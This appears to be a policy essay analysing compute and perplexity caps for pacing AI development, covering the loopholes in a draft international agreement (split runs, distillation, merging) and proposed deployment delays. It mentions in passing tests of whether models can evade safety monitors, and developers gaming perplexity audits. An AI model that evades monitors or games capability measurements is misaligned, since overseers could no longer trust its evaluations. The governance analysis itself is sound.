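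Companies would also have an incentive to describe capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting all of a company's work would be the simplest definition and the hardest to evade. They leave out some activities so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and outside customers. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, but they don't worry much about activities that take little compute. Giving those activities little weight is reasonable for a company total but would be a bad principle for a lineage, because merging models takes almost no compute and can carry the training of a dozen models into one.

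Such a rule would need different records from those for a lineage. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database in which each company logs its workloads in chip-hours, along with the chip type, user, model and data. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Companies may disclose some of this without a law. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives a snapshot of how it allocates its compute and promises outside evaluators access to check such figures.

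### The draft agreement of 2025

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combined limits on runs with a limit on facilities in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by a backward pass or another search method, so evolution strategies would count. The draft counts operations both as performed and as their 16-bit equivalent and uses the higher figure, so a developer can't lower its total by switching number formats.

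Neither the definitions nor the article on training contains a rule for adding up the compute of successive runs. A developer could pretrain a new model with 9.9×10^23 FLOP and then carry out ten post-training runs of 9×10^22 FLOP each. The model would have received 1.89×10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the main limit, though no run exceeded the limit that applied to it.

The definitions can also make it unlawful to split a run for innocent reasons. Pretraining is the run that "initially" optimizes the weights, and any later run is post-training. A single pretraining run of 8×10^23 FLOP is therefore within the limit. But if the developer stops halfway and later starts a second run of 4×10^23 FLOP from the saved weights, the second run appears to count as post-training, at four times the post-training limit. Eight runs of 10^23 FLOP each would be lawful. The drafters probably did not intend this,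 since according to their notes the lower limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. They could fix much of it by applying both limits to the weights rather than to each run.

For now, inspectors would have to add up the compute used in related runs. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. If they noticed that a ninth run continued the eighth, they could withhold approval. The 1990 PNET protocol similarly relied on consent for large group explosions. Requiring approval makes it harder to split a large run into smaller ones, but developers would not know in advance how many runs the inspectors would accept.

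The draft cites the TTBT as a precedent for a numerical cap. That treaty had a similar gap until 1990, when the two governments defined what counted as one test.

For facilities, the draft uses the capacity of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster has to be in a declared, monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.5 = 7.9×10^15 FLOP per second

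They would need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, five months to reach 10^23 and four years to reach 10^24. The capacity limit therefore makes a large secret run very slow, whatever the owner calls it. But an owner could take an openly released model and post-train it for a year in steps just below 10^22 FLOP, without having to report any step or get approval for it. The total would be about 2.5×10^23 FLOP, two and a half times the post-training limit.

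The draft also has to define what counts as one cluster. Chips belong together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if someone networks them to do a job together. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas explosions under the PNET form a group only if they are close in both time and distance. Read literally, the first condition would count 20 H100s in a shared building as one cluster even if two unrelated companies owned ten each. The third would cover ten sites with 16 chips each, training one model over ordinary connections, but inspectors would have to find the sites and discover that they were working together. If communication took no time, those ten sites could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months.

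A limit on memory makes this harder. A cluster needs monitoring if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Common training programs use about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a site within the limit could train a full copy of a model with at most about 80 billion weights. To train a larger model, the sites would have to use less memory per weight or divide each copy among them, and dividing copies requires much more communication than occasional averaging.

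### Two limits on the PNET's pattern

For training compute, the lower of the PNET's two limits has to apply to each lineage rather than each training job. A literal translation of the treaty would apply it to each job and set a limit ten times higher for each lineage. The lower limit would then constrain very little because, although ten explosions at the limit don't make a 1.5 Mt weapon, ten jobs at the limit do make a model with ten times the compute.

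The upper limit could apply to a family of models, all connected by shared weights or by one model teaching another. But families chain together as PNET groups do. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, and a thousand strangers each fine-tune it with 10^23. The family total is 1.09×10^26, although no model in it has received more than 9.1×10^24. Under a family limit of 10^26, the next person to fine-tune the model would break the law because of the compute the others had used. Counting only a model's ancestors avoids this problem, because the strangers' models are not ancestors of one another.

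That suggests the following rule:

1. No model's weight lineage may exceed 10^25 FLOP.
2. No model's total may exceed 10^26 FLOP when all its other ancestors are included, with each operation counted once.
3. If the total in the second clause is above 10^25, an inspector must approve the records of every ancestor before training starts.

| Case | Lineage, FLOP | With all ancestors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
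| 1.2×10^25 in two halves, a year apart | 1.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 | Unlawful |
| Two unrelated models of 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 each | 6×10^24 each | Lawful |
| A stranger adds 10^23 to a released model of 9×10^24 | 9.1×10^24 | 9.1×10^24 | Lawful |
| Twelve specialists merged | 4.2×10^25 | 4.2×10^25 | Unlawful |
| The same twelve distilled into a student | 6.1×10^24 | 4.2×10^25 | Lawful with approved records |
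| A student of one 10^26 teacher | 6.1×10^24 | 1.06×10^26 | Unlawful |
| A student of a closed model whose compute is unknown | 6.1×10^24 | Unknown | Unlawful until the teacher's owner supplies a figure |

The rule does well on split runs and unrelated models, and it gives companies that sell text for training a reason to supply compute figures with it. It does worst on the twelve specialists. Merging them is unlawful but distilling them is allowed, though the merged and distilled models might be about equally capable. The ten-to-one ratio causes this difference. The PNET could set a generous upper limit because the problem with a large group was concealment, which measurement could solve, but even perfect records of the twelve specialists do not reduce what the student model learns from them.

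Lowering the second limit to 3×10^25 would let a student learn from at most seven such specialists. If the second limit were as low as the first, a teacher's compute would count in full, and R1's weakest student would be as restricted as its strongest. The ratio between the limits is in effect a guess about how much of a teacher's compute benefits a student. A ratio of about three seems more defensible than ten because distillation often appears to save several times the compute, but the evidence varies too much to settle on a number.

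The second limit would also be much harder to enforce, because tests can show fairly reliably that two sets of weights are linked, but they can identify a teacher only if the tester starts with a good guess. A developer that hid its teachers would face only the first limit.

### The case against counting operations

Even a perfect count of operations would not keep models at the same level of ability, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less compute each year. The draft agreement uses an older estimate of three times. A cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall as follows to keep allowing the same capability:

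| Years after the start | If compute needs fall threefold a year | If they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |

By the third year at the faster rate, 16 H100s running at half speed could reach the limit in less than two years. The draft raises the concern that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that nobody could or should monitor them.

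One response is to lower the limit as methods improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this, or raise the limit if that proved safe. If the unit is a lineage, a developer that had lawfully used 5×10^25 FLOP on a model before the limit fell to 3.3×10^25 could do no further training on it, even to correct a dangerous fault. A simple sum also gives each year's operations the same weight, although at the sixfold rate 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as 3.6×10^26 did in 2024.

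The draft agreement responds by restricting research on better methods. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on compute wouldn't hold without it. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

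This objection became stronger in December 2026. Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, so a cap at that level would have permitted them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, but as a threshold for regulation, not a cap. McCandlish also argued that rules should take into account what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

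backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The arithmetic supports some of this concern. The draft agreement's authors think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100s. At half speed, that many chips would take about eight months to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only 23 days to perform 10^25. If dangerous models need only the smaller amount, a secret project could use a tenth as many chips for the same eight months and be much harder to find.

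Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" models does not mean the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 FLOP, and that training a model of that level with the methods of late 2026 would still take about 10^26. If so, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would constrain the most capable models, at least for a while.

The best argument for FLOP is that a developer can calculate the number before training begins. The draft agreement describes limiting capabilities directly as preferable, but says nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A compute limit can stop a run before there is a model to copy. It will also stop some harmless runs and permit some dangerous ones, and dangerous runs below the limit become more common every year that it stays the same.

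### Limits on what a model can do

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules.

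Perplexity comes from the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

If OpenAI's published figures use natural logarithms, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.5, as though the model were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time. A cap would forbid developers to go below a set value. Unlike a compute cap, it would automatically account for better pretraining methods. Developers could also check perplexity repeatedly during pretraining, which they can't do with most capability tests, and stop before reaching the limit. The cap would apply in the same way however training was divided among jobs, owners and sites. But perplexity does not measure a model's ability relative to people's, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

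A cap on loss also misses reinforcement learning. A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher on Anthropic's capability index. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concluded that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A cap on pretraining alone might push companies toward smaller base models with more post-training, which could be less safe.

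Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If that also held for the leading companies, the cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once post-training was the only legal way to improve models.

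Developers could also make a model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but they might find it harder to judge a new way of cutting text into tokens or a different training objective. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the cap ended or someone broke it. They still think a perplexity cap would be better than no cap, because the delay would be useful and governments or companies could add other limits later.

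Comparing companies requires a common test. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham explain that OpenAI measured its models on held-out text from its own codebase. Kaplan notes that each company uses its own data and units. According to Faisal, this means that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues expect a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of texts.

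Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but also wants three other measurements: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the results. The first two measurements apply to a model and the third to a company. A capability score taken after post-training would have shown what o3 could do, but only after o3 was trained, so it is better suited to deciding how a company may use a model than whether it may train one.

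Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a limit of that kind, under which companies would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on research compute about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and would ideally have both. A delay also needs a unit, because someone has to decide when a continuously trained model counts as a new one. If every update restarts the delay, a company that updates its model weekly can never use the latest version, and if no update does, the delay applies only once. elifland and romeo mention an alternative that avoids this question, which is to let a company use any model no more capable than those it had trained a given number of months earlier.
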